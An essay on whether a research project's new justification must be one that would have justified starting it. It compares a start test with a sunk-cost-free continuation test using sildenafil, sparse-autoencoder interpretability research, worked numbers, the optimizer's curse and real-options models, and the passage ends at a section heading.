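# Whether a research project's new justification must be one that would have justified starting it

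## What the test asks, and a worked example

A research project usually begins with a reason to think it will do some good. That reason may stop applying before the project ends, for example because an experiment fails or a rival group solves the problem first, and the people involved then have to decide whether to stop. Often they find a new reason to continue. It may be a real discovery about what the work is good for, or it may mostly be a way to keep the project going, and even the researchers can find it hard to tell which. One proposed test is to ask whether the new reason would have been enough to start the project. People disagree about whether a project should have to pass this test, because a half-finished project is in a different position from one that nobody has begun.

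Sildenafil went through a change of this kind. Pfizer developed it in the late 1980s as a treatment for angina, chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle gets too little blood. According to *Repurposing drugs in oncology (ReDO)*, a review of possible cancer uses for sildenafil and related drugs, the first clinical trials began in 1991, and some participants reported erections as a side effect. Interest in using it for angina waned. The first trials for erectile dysfunction began in 1993 and went well, and the US Food and Drug Administration eventually approved the drug, which Pfizer sold as Viagra.

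An *impact route* is the chain of steps by which people expect a piece of research to do good. Sildenafil was first expected to block an enzyme, which would improve blood flow and so reduce chest pain. A *revised impact route* is a different chain that supporters offer, after the project has begun, as the reason for continuing it. For sildenafil, the compound and the enzyme stayed the same, but the patients and the benefit changed. This was *redirection*, which means keeping a project's people, tools or findings and using them for a new purpose. The alternative is *abandonment*, which means ending the project and releasing its people and money for other work.

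Most of the literature calls an impact route a "theory of change". The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, describes a theory of change as a logical chain of cause and effect from a proposal's inputs and outputs to its outcomes. It tells officials to state the assumptions in that chain. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey of research on making AI systems safe, gives a theory of change for each research agenda it lists. Effective Thesis' *Creating a Theory of Change*, a guide for people planning research, recommends writing one at the start and updating it as new information arises.

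So revising a route is ordinary good practice, but it is also worryingly easy. *What just happened?*, a critical history of AI alignment research, points out that the future could go in so many ways that a motivated researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which a given line of work matters.

### The start test

The *start test* is a response to that worry. It asks one question about a revised impact route:

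> Would this route, on its own, have warranted beginning the project?

"On its own" means that hopes attached to the first route don't count. If a project began as a possible cure and survives as a source of useful data, only the data count. "Warranted" means that the new route has to be better than other uses of the same people and money. "Beginning" means that the new route has to justify all the money and work the project takes, including what has already been spent.

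The wording of the start test comes from no particular author. The most similar published test is from the management writer Peter Drucker (2017), who told organisations in *Planned Abandonment*, a handout adapted from his books, to ask of everything they do whether, if they were not doing it already, they would "knowing what we now know, go into it". The start test is narrower because it covers only the reason added later, while Drucker's question covers all the reasons for an activity, old and new.

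AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, has recently had a dispute of this kind over sparse autoencoders. These tools break a network's internal activity into pieces a person can understand. The Google DeepMind team behind *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* took them up as a possible way to get an interpretable representation of any internal state of a model. The team spent much of 2024 on this, then cut back after poor results on practical tasks. *Position* (2025) makes a revised case for the tool, arguing that even if sparse autoencoders do badly with concepts researchers already have in mind, they are good at finding concepts nobody was looking for. The Google DeepMind team mostly agreed, but still doubted that the tool was useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

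### Two readings of the question

In the start test, "would have warranted" is ambiguous about which knowledge counts. On the *original-knowledge reading*, we judge the revised route by what people knew when the project began. On the *present-knowledge reading*, we judge it by what people know now, but as if nobody had built anything yet. Drucker's question fits the present-knowledge reading because it includes the words "now know".

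The difference can decide a case. When Pfizer began work on sildenafil, researchers did not yet know the biology behind its second use. *Established and emerging therapeutic uses of PDE type 5 inhibitors* recounts that they identified nitric oxide as a key chemical signal in erections only in 1990. Sildenafil acts on the signalling pathway that nitric oxide sets off. A planner in the late 1980s could hardly have described the second route, let alone used it to justify a drug programme, so the route fails on the original-knowledge reading.

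By 1993, the mechanism was known, volunteers had reported the effect, and the existing treatments for erectile dysfunction were experimental injections, unlicensed antidepressants and herbal remedies. A company that knew all this but didn't have sildenafil would have had a decent case for trying to develop a similar drug. So the route probably passes the test on the present-knowledge reading, even though it fails on the original-knowledge reading.

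Some people would drop the original-knowledge reading for this reason, but it does not require planners to have foreseen the exact route. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and invites us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. That seems right about specific routes. Planners could still have roughly estimated how likely the work was to turn up something useful and how valuable that would be, then asked whether the prospect justified the work. The estimate would be shaky, but estimates of a project's first route are often shaky too.

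Whichever reading one picks, the start test charges the revised route for the whole journey from nothing to a finished project.

### The continuation test

The main alternative, the *continuation test*, compares the value of finishing the project from here with the value of the best other use of the resources still needed. It depends on separating those resources from the ones already spent, which it does not count.

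A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. The *remaining cost* is what must still be spent to finish, valued at what those resources would achieve elsewhere. The continuation test excludes sunk cost and counts remaining cost in full. The UK government likewise tells its officials to leave sunk costs out of appraisals, because an appraisal should concern only decisions still to be made.

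Under the same guidance, officials should still consider what else they could do with resources they have already paid for. Suppose a laboratory has bought a microscope for a project that is now in doubt. Most of the purchase price may be gone for good, but the laboratory could still sell the microscope or lend it to another team, and keeping it means giving up those benefits. Likewise, keeping a skilled team on a weak project means giving up the better work it could be doing, even if its salaries are already in the budget.

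Leaving out past spending raises a project's ratio of benefits to costs as the work proceeds, even if its total costs and benefits stay the same. *Technical note on the treatment of prior costs in transport cost-benefit analysis* (2024), from Transport for NSW, the transport department of the Australian state of New South Wales, works through a hypothetical project with total costs of $100 and benefits of $150. If analysts count every cost, the ratio stays at 1.5 from the first business case to the end. If they leave out money already spent, the ratio is 1.9 by the final business case, 3.3 halfway through delivery and 6.3 when delivery is 80 per cent complete.

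Transport for NSW wants its analysts to include earlier costs so that appraisals are consistent. Its rule is a bit odd, because it treats the cost of preparing a business case as sunk if the department scraps the project but not if the project goes ahead. On the ordinary definition, the cost is sunk either way. The practical concern is reasonable, though. A benefit-cost ratio that rises only because money has already been spent is poor evidence that the project was a good idea, even if it may still be the right ratio for deciding whether to finish the project.

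The project in that note also keeps its purpose throughout. The start test applies the same full-cost accounting to a project whose purpose has changed. This case is harder because the benefits differ from those people had in mind when they agreed to the costs.

*Option value* is the extra worth a project has because later choices can depend on what people learn along the way. *Option value an introductory guide* gives the definition economists use for investments, which is the expected value when the investor can wait and resolve some uncertainty first, minus the expected value without that possibility. Research has plenty of option value because a team can usually stop early or change course once the first results are in. The UK government recommends analysing such options for highly uncertain projects, but warns that the probabilities this requires can give a false impression of precision.

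### A project with numbers

Suppose a project takes 7 researcher-years to learn whether its first route to impact works, and 3 more to finish. If one unit of value is what a researcher-year normally yields elsewhere, the whole project has to yield more than 10 units to beat the alternatives.

The first route pays 40 if it works, and the probability that it works is 0.3. Its expected payoff is 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is more than the full cost of 10, so starting the project was a sensible bet. (It was somewhat better than those two numbers suggest, because the team can stop after 7 researcher-years if the news is bad. That is option value.)

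The team spends the 7 researcher-years, and the first route fails. But during the work the team has found a fallback route worth 6, which it can complete with the remaining 3 researcher-years.

The example makes two further assumptions. First, the fallback relies on tools that the team built during the first 7 researcher-years, so anyone starting from nothing would need all 10, even knowing what the team knows now. If part of the 7 had produced only knowledge, nobody would need to repeat that part, and the present-knowledge reading would count fewer researcher-years. Second, at the outset, a well-informed planner would have given a 0.5 chance that those 7 researcher-years would turn up the fallback, whether or not the first route worked.

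On the present-knowledge reading, the fallback is certain but the tools do not exist. Someone would have to spend 10 to get 6.

Under the original-knowledge reading, the planner decides at the start, with only the prospect of a fallback to justify the project. The team spends the first 7 researcher-years in every case. Half the time, it finds nothing and stops, for a net loss of 7. The other half, it finds the fallback and spends 3 more to gain 6, for a net loss of 4. The average loss is 5.5. This is worse than the present-knowledge figure because the planner has to commit researcher-years to the search without knowing whether it will succeed.

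The continuation test is only about how to use the next 3 researcher-years, given that the team already has the tools and can't recover the 7 researcher-years it has spent. The next 3 would yield 6 on this project and 3 elsewhere.

| Test | Calculation | Result | Verdict on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start test, present-knowledge reading | 6 − 10 | −4 | Fails |
| Start test, original-knowledge reading | −7 + 0.5 × (6 − 3) | −5.5 | Fails |
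| Continuation test | 6 − 3 | +3 | Passes |

These sums are all correct and consistent with one another. The difference between −4 and +3 is the 7 researcher-years already spent, which the present-knowledge reading counts against the fallback and the continuation test leaves out. The fallback would never have justified starting this project, but finishing it would yield twice what the same work normally yields elsewhere. The team can use its next 3 researcher-years only once, so it needs to know which verdict should govern the decision.

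## The case for the test

Drucker's question about whether we would go into an activity today helps managers look at their own work as a newcomer would. He thought they needed this help because old work ties up good people. In *Management Challenges for the 21st Century* (1999), the source of much of his handout, he argues that keeping an outdated activity going is hard and slow, so it falls to an organisation's most capable staff, who then can't start anything new. A research group that keeps its best engineer on a fading project loses whatever that engineer would otherwise have built.

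Drucker wanted organisations to ask the question on a schedule, because abandonment is never popular and managers will otherwise put it off. In *The Theory of the Business* (Harvard Business Review, 1994), he suggested asking it every three years about every product, service, policy and distribution channel. At one company he describes in the book, managers at every level examined one part of the business on the first Monday of each month, and covered all of it within a year. They typically made three or four major decisions a year about what to offer, and perhaps twice as many about how to offer it. The company grew more than fourfold in eight or nine years and credited this policy with at least half the growth. This is weak evidence, because the estimate is the company's own and there was no comparison group.

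A schedule also helps in research because it prompts a team to ask the question while things are going well. A team that waits until its first impact route has failed will be asking when its members most want to find another. Drucker insisted that managers question their successes as regularly as their failures. He also admired a company that gave the job to junior staff. In an interview quoted in TIME's *The Drucker Difference*, he says that a different group of younger employees met there every three months to ask the question about one segment of the business. One advantage is that junior people are less likely to have proposed the work.

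If the answer is "no", the organisation has to act, and Drucker rules out commissioning another study. But it can act without stopping the work. He describes a large publisher that spent nothing on promoting its backlist, the older titles that bring in practically all of a publisher's profits. An outside director asked whether the firm would handle the backlist this way if it were starting now. Everyone said no, so the firm set up a separate unit to promote and sell those titles. Within two years, backlist sales had almost tripled.

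Drucker says outright abandonment is always right for an activity whose supporters say only that it still has a few good years left, and for one whose only defence is that the accountants have already written off its cost. The case he considers most important is an old activity that starves a new and growing one. But elsewhere, according to the Drucker Institute's *Drucker’s Enduring Questions*, he accepted that abandonment is sometimes the wrong answer or impossible, and said that an organisation should then at least limit what it puts in.

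Many projects with a revised impact route would be what Drucker calls "also-rans", which are neither clear candidates for more investment nor obvious ones for abandonment. He includes "repair jobs", activities that might become worthwhile after a major change. An organisation keeps its also-rans for as long as they yield results, but gives them the same resources as before or fewer. Capable people stay on them only if they couldn't contribute more to something better. In the worked example, this rule would probably let the team finish the fallback, since the team's time is worth more there than elsewhere. A manager who followed Drucker could therefore answer "no" to his question and still keep the project.

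Drucker's question is about what we know now, so it supports only the present-knowledge reading of the start test. He also wants managers to look back for mistaken assumptions, and says the exercise forces them to ask why something that looked promising five years earlier didn't work. But he never requires that today's reason should have been convincing then, so the original-knowledge reading needs a different argument.

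### Suspicious convergence

Drucker gives managers a reason to re-examine old work, but he doesn't explain why a *new* justification for it should be especially doubtful. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about how people choose between good causes, offers an explanation, which he calls suspicious convergence. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare. Oliver then says that the opera is best for human welfare too. Eleanor may reasonably suspect that he began with his love of opera and went looking for reasons.

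Her suspicion has a statistical basis. Suppose every possible donation were scored on both aims and the scores were plotted. If the aims were unrelated, the points would form a shapeless cloud, and the best donation for one aim would be no more likely than any other to be the best for the other. If the aims were perfectly correlated, the points would fall on a line and the same donation would be best for both. Most pairs of aims are somewhere in between, and the points form a rough ellipse, so the best donation for the first aim is probably good for the second but unlikely to be the best.

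This is partly because of trade-offs at the extremes. Most people who run fast also tend to throw well, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. The rest is chance, because success on the second aim also depends on things that don't help with the first. Many options are very good for the first aim without being the best, and at least one of them will probably do well on those other things. For example, a fast serve helps in tennis, but the fastest servers are not the best players.

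Suppose there are 100 research projects, with normally distributed scores on two aims and a correlation of 0.5 between them. On average, the best project for the second aim will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on that aim. The best project for the first aim will average only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean on the second. That is a good score, but a team that chose its project for the first aim and now cares about the second could probably do a lot better by choosing again.

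Convergence is less surprising when there are few options or when the two aims are closely related. If a laboratory's equipment suits only three kinds of experiment, it wouldn't be surprising for the same one to be best for both aims. Direct evidence about the new aim also helps, and Pfizer had it for sildenafil's second use. Lewis thinks such evidence is usually much stronger than a good score on something loosely related.

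Lewis also describes a warning sign that people can look for in themselves. They change their minds about something that should affect what they work on, but keep doing the same work and find new reasons for it. He sees this in people who chose a career before taking up effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and then conclude that the same career is also best by their new standards. He includes himself, since he is fairly confident that his decision to stay in medicine isn't really based on the merits.

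Supporters who make such arguments tend to point to some benefit that the old work has for the new aim, add that direct work on the new aim would be very speculative, and stop there. They seldom show that their own indirect route is less speculative, or that it beats other indirect routes. The details of the work also tend to stay the same. Lewis argues that if animal charities really owed most of their value to effects on the far future, their advocates should favour whichever animal charities have the largest such effects, but they usually recommend the same ones as before. Similarly, a research team might announce a new route to impact but keep its old experiments, milestones and measures of success. Keeping these unchanged is probably a better sign of rationalisation than anything in the wording of the new argument.

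Lewis concedes that rejecting Oliver's arguments just because Oliver is biased would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. He still thinks listeners should partly discount what a partisan tells them, because partisans select the favourable evidence. But people who work on something may also know more about it than outsiders do. To separate knowledge from bias, Lewis suggests looking at the order in which people met the ideas. If those who came to the opera first accept Oliver's claim more often than those who thought about human welfare first, at least one group is probably biased. A research funder could try something similar by consulting people who know a project's tools well but had no part in building them.

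Lewis also concedes in passing, when he criticises people for keeping their old careers, that personal fit, the friction of moving and "sunk capital" can be reasons to stay. By "sunk capital" he presumably means training and other assets that are worth less in a new field. Any of these can make someone's existing work the best choice for a new aim, even when that person is unbiased. The tools a team has already built can give a half-finished project the same kind of advantage.

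### The selection discount

Even an unbiased team should lower its estimate of a new route if it chose that route from several. The worked example gives the fallback's true value as 6. A real team would have only an estimate, and it would usually have considered several routes before choosing one.

Suppose the team considers five routes, each truly worth 3. Its estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The team picks the route with the highest estimate.

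Each estimate is then 3 + 3*Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is 3 plus 3 times the largest of five such draws. The largest of five draws averages 1.163, so on average the best-looking route appears to be worth

3 + (1.163 × 3) ≈ 6.5.

Its true value is 3, the same as all the others. The *selection discount* is how much we should lower an estimate because it is the most favourable of several that people considered. Here the discount averages about 3.5.

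Under these assumptions, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the five routes will appear to be worth 6 or more. The winner will look better than it is unless all five errors are zero or negative, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. So the fallback that appears to be worth 6 could easily be worth 3, the same as the remaining cost, and the project would then only break even on the continuation test.

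*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) established the general result that people who take their estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. Selection causes this, because an option is more likely to come top if its value was overestimated.

The discount grows with the number of routes considered. With the same true value and the same size of error as before, the averages are:

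| Routes considered | Apparent value of the best-looking route | Selection discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 6.1 |

The size of the discount depends on how many routes to impact the team considered, including those it quietly dropped, so a funder who reads about one route in a proposal can't tell how large the discount should be. The problem is easier to see when lists of routes are public, as in interpretability, where researchers have published long ones.

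The five-route example is a severe case, because the routes are all equally good and the choice between them depends entirely on error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 if the true values are spaced 1 apart, and to 0.21 if they are spaced 2 apart, since the option that looks best then usually is the best. (The original paper had put the last two figures much lower, at 0.22 and 0.05, because of an error in a simulation.)

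Errors in a real team's estimates are also unlikely to be independent. If one optimistic person estimates every route, the estimates will share some of the error. The shared part raises every estimate equally, so it doesn't affect which route ranks highest and adds nothing to the selection discount. The team still has to correct for it, and can't learn its size by calculating the selection discount.

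Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves every estimate towards what options of that kind are usually worth. The noisier the estimates, the further they should move. According to a statistics blog post about the paper, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), both the paper and a similar article the blogger co-wrote a year after it use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method uses the whole set of options to help estimate each one.

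Suppose the team knows from experience that fallback routes are worth 3 on average, and that their true values have a standard deviation of 3, the same as the errors in its estimates. It should then move each estimate halfway towards 3. The fallback's estimate falls from 6 to 4.5, and finishing it still beats the alternative by 1.5. If fallback routes hardly differ in true value, the estimate falls almost to 3 and the gain nearly disappears. A team that correctly adjusts all its estimates in this way doesn't need to subtract anything more for having picked the highest.

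Rival projects need the same treatment. The worked example values the team's time at its normal yield elsewhere, which needs no selection discount. But if the rival is one exciting proposal picked from a long list of ideas, its estimate is probably too high as well. It may need a larger discount than the fallback, because nobody has yet done any work that might expose its problems.

### Why the full starting cost does not follow

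These arguments show that a reason found late should count for less, and that its supporters should compare the project with rival projects chosen directly for the new aim. The start test goes further by counting the work already done as part of what the new route requires. In the worked example, this raises the threshold from 3 to 10.

The higher bar has some merit. Of the five routes that are truly worth 3, the best-looking one will appear to clear a bar of 3 about 97 per cent of the time, even though finishing it would gain nothing over the alternative. It will appear to clear a bar of 10 only about 5 per cent of the time. The higher bar also doesn't require the team to admit how many routes it considered or how rough its estimates were. Laboratory experiments on persistence give some reason to doubt that people can correct for these things fairly when they are attached to a project, so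 a crude rule that they can't easily bend has some appeal.

The problem is that the extra requirement depends on how long the project has been running. Suppose two teams have the same fallback, the same evidence for it and 3 researcher-years of work left, but one has already used 7 researcher-years and the other 70. Their estimates need the same selection discount. Yet if all the earlier work would have to be repeated, the present-knowledge reading requires the first team's route to be worth more than 10 researcher-years and the second's more than 73. A team that has used only 1 researcher-year but has considered thirty possible routes needs the largest discount, yet its threshold is only 4, which its best-looking route will almost certainly clear. Time already spent may be a rough guide to how attached people are to a project, but their bias doesn't grow in proportion to it.

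The higher bar also stops good projects. If the fallback were really worth 8, finishing it would beat the alternative by 5, but it would fail the start test even if the team estimated its value perfectly. With errors as large as those in the example, the fallback would pass only about a quarter of the time, and only because the team had overestimated it.

Lewis's argument also doesn't support counting the project's tools against it as if they still had to be built. He argues that a project chosen for one aim is unlikely to be the best available for another, and the way to find out is to compare it with the alternatives as they now are. That comparison should include the fact that this project's tools exist and a rival's may not. Treating the tools as unbuilt would hide that difference.

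Drucker says that the question about an asset is never "What have they cost?" but "What will they produce?" He was criticising managers who keep old assets because the accounts make them look free, but the principle also applies to managers tempted to drop a useful asset because it was expensive to build. He starts the review by asking whether we would go into the activity today. If the answer is "no", what to do next depends on what the people and tools can still produce.

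## The case for counting only what lies ahead

Drucker's advice to judge an asset by what it will produce is also standard in economics, and the continuation test applies it to projects. In *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste*, Walton finds that textbooks on economics and management broadly agree on this and often call it a fallacy to give weight to past spending.

Past spending is the same whatever a team decides, so it can't make one choice better than another. In the worked example, the team has used its first 7 researcher-years whether or not it finishes the fallback, so those years don't change the 3 units it would gain by finishing.

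### Two thresholds

Suppose a revised route is worth *V*, and a researcher-year yields *y* units elsewhere. Someone starting from nothing would need 10 researcher-years, so the project is worth starting for this route if *V* is more than 10*y*. The team needs only 3 more, so it should finish if *V* is more than 3*y*. In the worked example *y* is 1, so the thresholds are 10 and 3.

A route worth less than 3 fails both tests, and one worth more than 10 passes both. The tests give different results for a route worth between 3 and 10, such as the fallback, which is worth 6, even if everyone has reasoned well.

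The thresholds differ by the researcher time needed to rebuild what the team already has. If the fallback didn't use the team's tools, anyone could complete it in 3 researcher-years, and both thresholds would be 3. So the continuation test and the present-knowledge reading of the start test disagree only when the earlier work has produced something useful.

The continuation test can also require a team to stop. Suppose a promising new field opens up while the team is working, and a researcher-year there yields 2.5 units. The three researcher-years needed to finish the fallback would yield 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 units in the new field, more than the 6 the fallback would produce, so the team should stop. The fallback is no worse and the work left is the same, but the team's time has become more valuable. The break-even yield is 2 units per researcher-year. If another group could get 2 units of value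 from the tools, but only if this team gave them up, the threshold for finishing would rise by another 2.

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) works out what happens to people who count past spending. In one example, a slot machine pays $10 with a probability of one third, so a play is worth about $3.33 on average. The casino charges $3 for the first play and $4 for the next. An unbiased gambler plays once and leaves. A biased gambler who loses the first play feels that quitting would waste the $3, and in this example that feels as bad as losing another $1. A second play loses only 67 cents on average, so the biased gambler plays again. In longer games of this kind, the expected loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

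Knowing about the bias only partly solves the problem. A gambler who foresees playing twice calculates that the whole plan loses 11 cents on average, and declines to play. That avoids the loss but also gives up the first play, which was a good bet. Similarly, a research funder that can't trust itself to end failing projects may have to turn down risky ones that were worth trying.

### Charging for the same work twice

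On the present-knowledge reading, the start test includes the sunk cost, because it counts the first 7 researcher-years against the fallback a second time. A team that stops for this reason is letting past work decide the matter, although here the past work is a reason to stop rather than the usual reason to continue. A team can therefore continue a project for a reason that wouldn't have justified starting it without committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

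In Walton's example, Hillary has paid for half a canal and is deciding whether to pay for the rest. An economist would tell her to imagine that the half-finished canal were a natural feature of the landscape, and to finish it only if that would be worthwhile. She would then ignore the money already spent but still count the existing half of the canal. Under the present-knowledge reading, she would mistakenly ignore that half too, and decide as if the land had no canal on it.

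In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody says people "honour" sunk costs if they choose an option they would not have chosen had they not sunk the costs, all else being equal. By that definition, a team that drops the fallback because it fails the start test is honouring sunk costs, since the team would have finished the fallback if someone had given it the tools for free.

Doody reports that psychologists use the term "reverse sunk cost effect" for cases where past spending puts people off finishing a project, even though finishing is the better option. Suppose someone buys an old house to renovate and resell, and then the market falls. Finishing the renovation would now lose less money than selling the house as it is, but people are put off because the total outlay would exceed the eventual price. They would have gone ahead with the work if the house had been a gift.

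The original-knowledge reading doesn't count any effort twice, because its planner hasn't yet spent the 7 researcher-years. It is a fair way to judge whether the fallback was a good reason to start. Using that judgement to decide what to do now is a problem, because the choice the planner faced is no longer available.

Even so, a team may well be clinging to a fallback because of the years it has put in. If the new justification would not have justified starting the project, that may be a reason to look harder for this bias, but it isn't enough to show that the team is biased. A good question for the team is whether it would still finish the project if it had inherited the tools from strangers last week.

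### Why uncertainty widens the gap

So far the value of the fallback has been a known number. Real teams are usually unsure, and may learn more if they wait.

Suppose the fallback is equally likely to be worth 5 or 0, and other work again yields 1 unit per researcher-year. The fallback's average value is 2.5, and finishing it takes 3 researcher-years, so the team should stop if it must decide now. But suppose the team can learn the true value by waiting a few months, and keeping its tools in working order until then takes 0.4 researcher-years. It would then finish only if the value is 5, for a gain of 2. The average gain from waiting is 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the team should keep the tools and wait. If it had thrown them away, learning that the value was 5 wouldn't help, since nobody would put in 10 researcher-years for a result worth 5.

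Uncertainty has the opposite effect on a project that nobody has begun. Suppose such a project costs 10 and is worth either 15 or 6, with equal probability. Its average value is 10.5, so starting now gains 0.5 on average. But if the team will learn the value in a few months and waiting is free, it is better to wait and start only if the value is 15, which gains 2.5 on average. Starting now gains more than 0.5 if the team can stop on bad news, but still less than waiting, because some of the work would be wasted.

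So the threshold for starting rises and the threshold for continuing falls. The economist Avinash Dixit showed this in 1989 with a model of firms that enter and leave a market. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) explains the idea less formally, beginning with two habits of firms that the older theory struggled to explain. Firms don't invest until the price is well above their costs, and once in business they put up with losses for long periods. "Hysteresis" means this kind of dependence on history, where two firms facing the same price act differently because one is already in the market.

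*'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) gives figures for one version of Dixit's model. A firm pays 0.5 to set up and then 1 a year to operate. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and the product's price has no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent a year. If the firm ignored this volatility, it would enter when the price rose above 1.025, which covers its operating cost plus interest on the set-up cost, and leave when the price fell below 1. The best policy is to enter above 1.31 and leave below 0.80. At prices in between, a firm should stay in the market if it is already there and stay out otherwise. The set-up cost is only half a year's operating cost, yet it is enough to justify running at a loss of up to 20 per cent of operating cost.

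The firm tolerates these losses because it would have to pay the set-up cost again if it left and the price recovered. If it stays and things get worse, it can still leave later.

Weeds also shows that this result can fail for research. In her model, a firm pays to look for a discovery and sells the patent as soon as it makes one. The discovery arrives at random, after two years on average in her main example. The patent's value varies just as the price did. Measured on the same scale, research breaks even when the patent is worth 1.

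| Model | Start above | Stop below |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring uncertainty | 1.025 | 1.00 |
| Dixit's model of a firm in a market | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| Weeds's model of a research project | 2.36 | 1.06 |

In Weeds's model, the firm should stop while it can still expect a profit. A firm can make a discovery only once, and if it makes the discovery when the patent is worth little, it loses the chance to make it when the patent is worth more. Stopping preserves that chance. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the firm has no rivals and can restart cheaply. When restarting costs enough, the threshold for stopping falls below break-even again. In the worked example, rebuilding the tools would take more than twice as much work as finishing the fallback, so Dixit's result is probably the better guide. But for a team whose tools are a software library that would still run in three years,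 pausing may be sensible even if the work is going reasonably well.

O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, describe a "zone of inaction" in which a firm does best to wait for more information. A firm in this zone may be right to carry on even when it expects to lose money, and should leave only when its expected losses exceed the value of keeping the option open. They tested this on a large sample of public corporations closing business units. Uncertainty made firms less likely to leave an industry, but only where entering and leaving involved large sunk costs. The effect was strongest in technologically intensive industries.

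Sunk costs are hard to observe directly, so O'Brien and Folta used technological intensity as a sign of them. Technologically intensive industries differ from others in many ways, and biased managers might also hope for a recovery more easily when the future is unclear. The pattern fits Dixit's theory well but doesn't show that the managers were reasoning correctly.

O'Brien and Folta conclude that it is entirely rational to pay attention to sunk costs when deciding whether to leave a market, and that the idea of a sunk-cost fallacy rests on an outdated model of economic rationality. I think this overstates their case. Their argument depends on the cost of coming back, which lies in the future. A firm that had inherited its factory would have the same reason to stay as one that had paid for it. And if a firm once paid a fortune for equipment that is now cheap to replace, its past spending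 gives it no reason to stay. The standard view still holds, as long as one counts the value of waiting.

### Can past investment itself be a reason?

Some philosophers and economists go further and defend acting on sunk costs as such. In the version of the example where other work yields 2.5 units per researcher-year, finishing the fallback produces 6 units, while the same time spent on other work would produce 7.5. To justify continuing, their arguments would have to show that acting on sunk costs is worth another 1.5 units.

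The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1993 that people can use their dislike of waste as a means of self-control. Walton quotes his example, in which Nozick thinks it would be good for him to go to more concerts but knows that he often won't feel like going on the night. He therefore buys tickets in advance, even though the box office will still have some, because he won't want to waste them. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that the same trait can help convince other people. A friend who doubts that you will come may believe it after seeing your ticket, if the friend knows that you dislike waste.

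Researchers do need this kind of help. The last year of a long study is often tedious, and a group that expects to lose motivation might pay for equipment early so that giving up would feel wasteful. The best objection is that Nozick has given a reason to have the habit but not to act on it in any particular case. (According to Doody, this is largely why the writer David Steele criticised Nozick's argument in 1996.) Having a ticket doesn't make the concert any better. If you would be glad to have gone, you already had a reason to go, and if you wouldn't, the habit has wasted your evening. So self-control can get a tired team through a project that passes the continuation test, but it adds no value to one that fails. At most, quitting once may weaken the habit for next time, and the continuation test can count that as a future loss.

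Walton builds on the same idea. He thinks many arguments from past investment are really about commitment, as when a legislature passes a law that limits what it can do later. He allows that some such arguments are fallacious and finds others hard to judge, such as that of a doctoral student who feels unable to give up a thesis after five years of work.

But spending money on something doesn't always commit you to it. As Doody says, you might buy an opera ticket to make yourself go, or to have the choice of going if you feel like it. Most research funding is more like the second case. The funder pays to find out whether a route works, and nobody has promised to carry on if it doesn't. Any promise the team did make was probably about the original purpose, and a team that promised a cure doesn't keep its word by delivering a data set. Promises to particular people, such as patients in a trial,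 can be worth more than 1.5 units, but then the reason to continue is the promise, not the amount already spent.

According to IESE, a business school, the psychologists Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who can't rank two options may pick one and then reasonably stick with it for the sake of consistency. That could help a team choose between two projects whose benefits it can't compare, but it wouldn't justify keeping a project that the team can see is worse.

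#### Redeeming past sacrifices

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), Thomas Kelly argues that although we can't change past events, what we do now can affect how much they were worth. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples. If other people have made large sacrifices for a valuable goal, you might prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain, and this preference could give you a reason to pursue the goal yourself. The preference doesn't seem irrational, and many people would feel it strongly if volunteers had endured a painful trial for a treatment that was nearly ready.

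Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) objects that the argument needs a theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. Without one, any expensive mistake would give us a reason to continue, and a bigger mistake might give us a stronger one. Researcher-years also seem a poor candidate for redemption, since the researchers received salaries and may have enjoyed the work.

A project that has changed its purpose faces a more specific difficulty. In a passage that Doody quotes, Kelly describes wanting past sacrifices to help bring about the state of affairs for which people "originally made" them. A revised impact route leads to a different state of affairs. The volunteers in the first sildenafil trials signed up to help develop a heart drug, not a treatment for erectile dysfunction. Perhaps some of them wanted to contribute to useful medicine of any kind, but if the goal is that broad, a team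 can also redeem their sacrifice by publishing what it learned and moving on.

Still, of all these arguments, Kelly's most plausibly identifies a benefit that the continuation test might miss, because that benefit depends entirely on what people gave up earlier. The benefit could reasonably be worth 1.5 units where volunteers took serious risks and the original goal is still achievable. I expect such cases to be rare among projects looking for a new purpose.

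*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) defends a similar idea about a person's own life. It accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment isn't sunk while we can still change its significance, which is roughly what it contributes to our excellence as agents who pursue goals over time. This may be a good reason for a scientist to finish a book in retirement, but it is a weaker reason for a funder to pay for the book.

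#### Reputation

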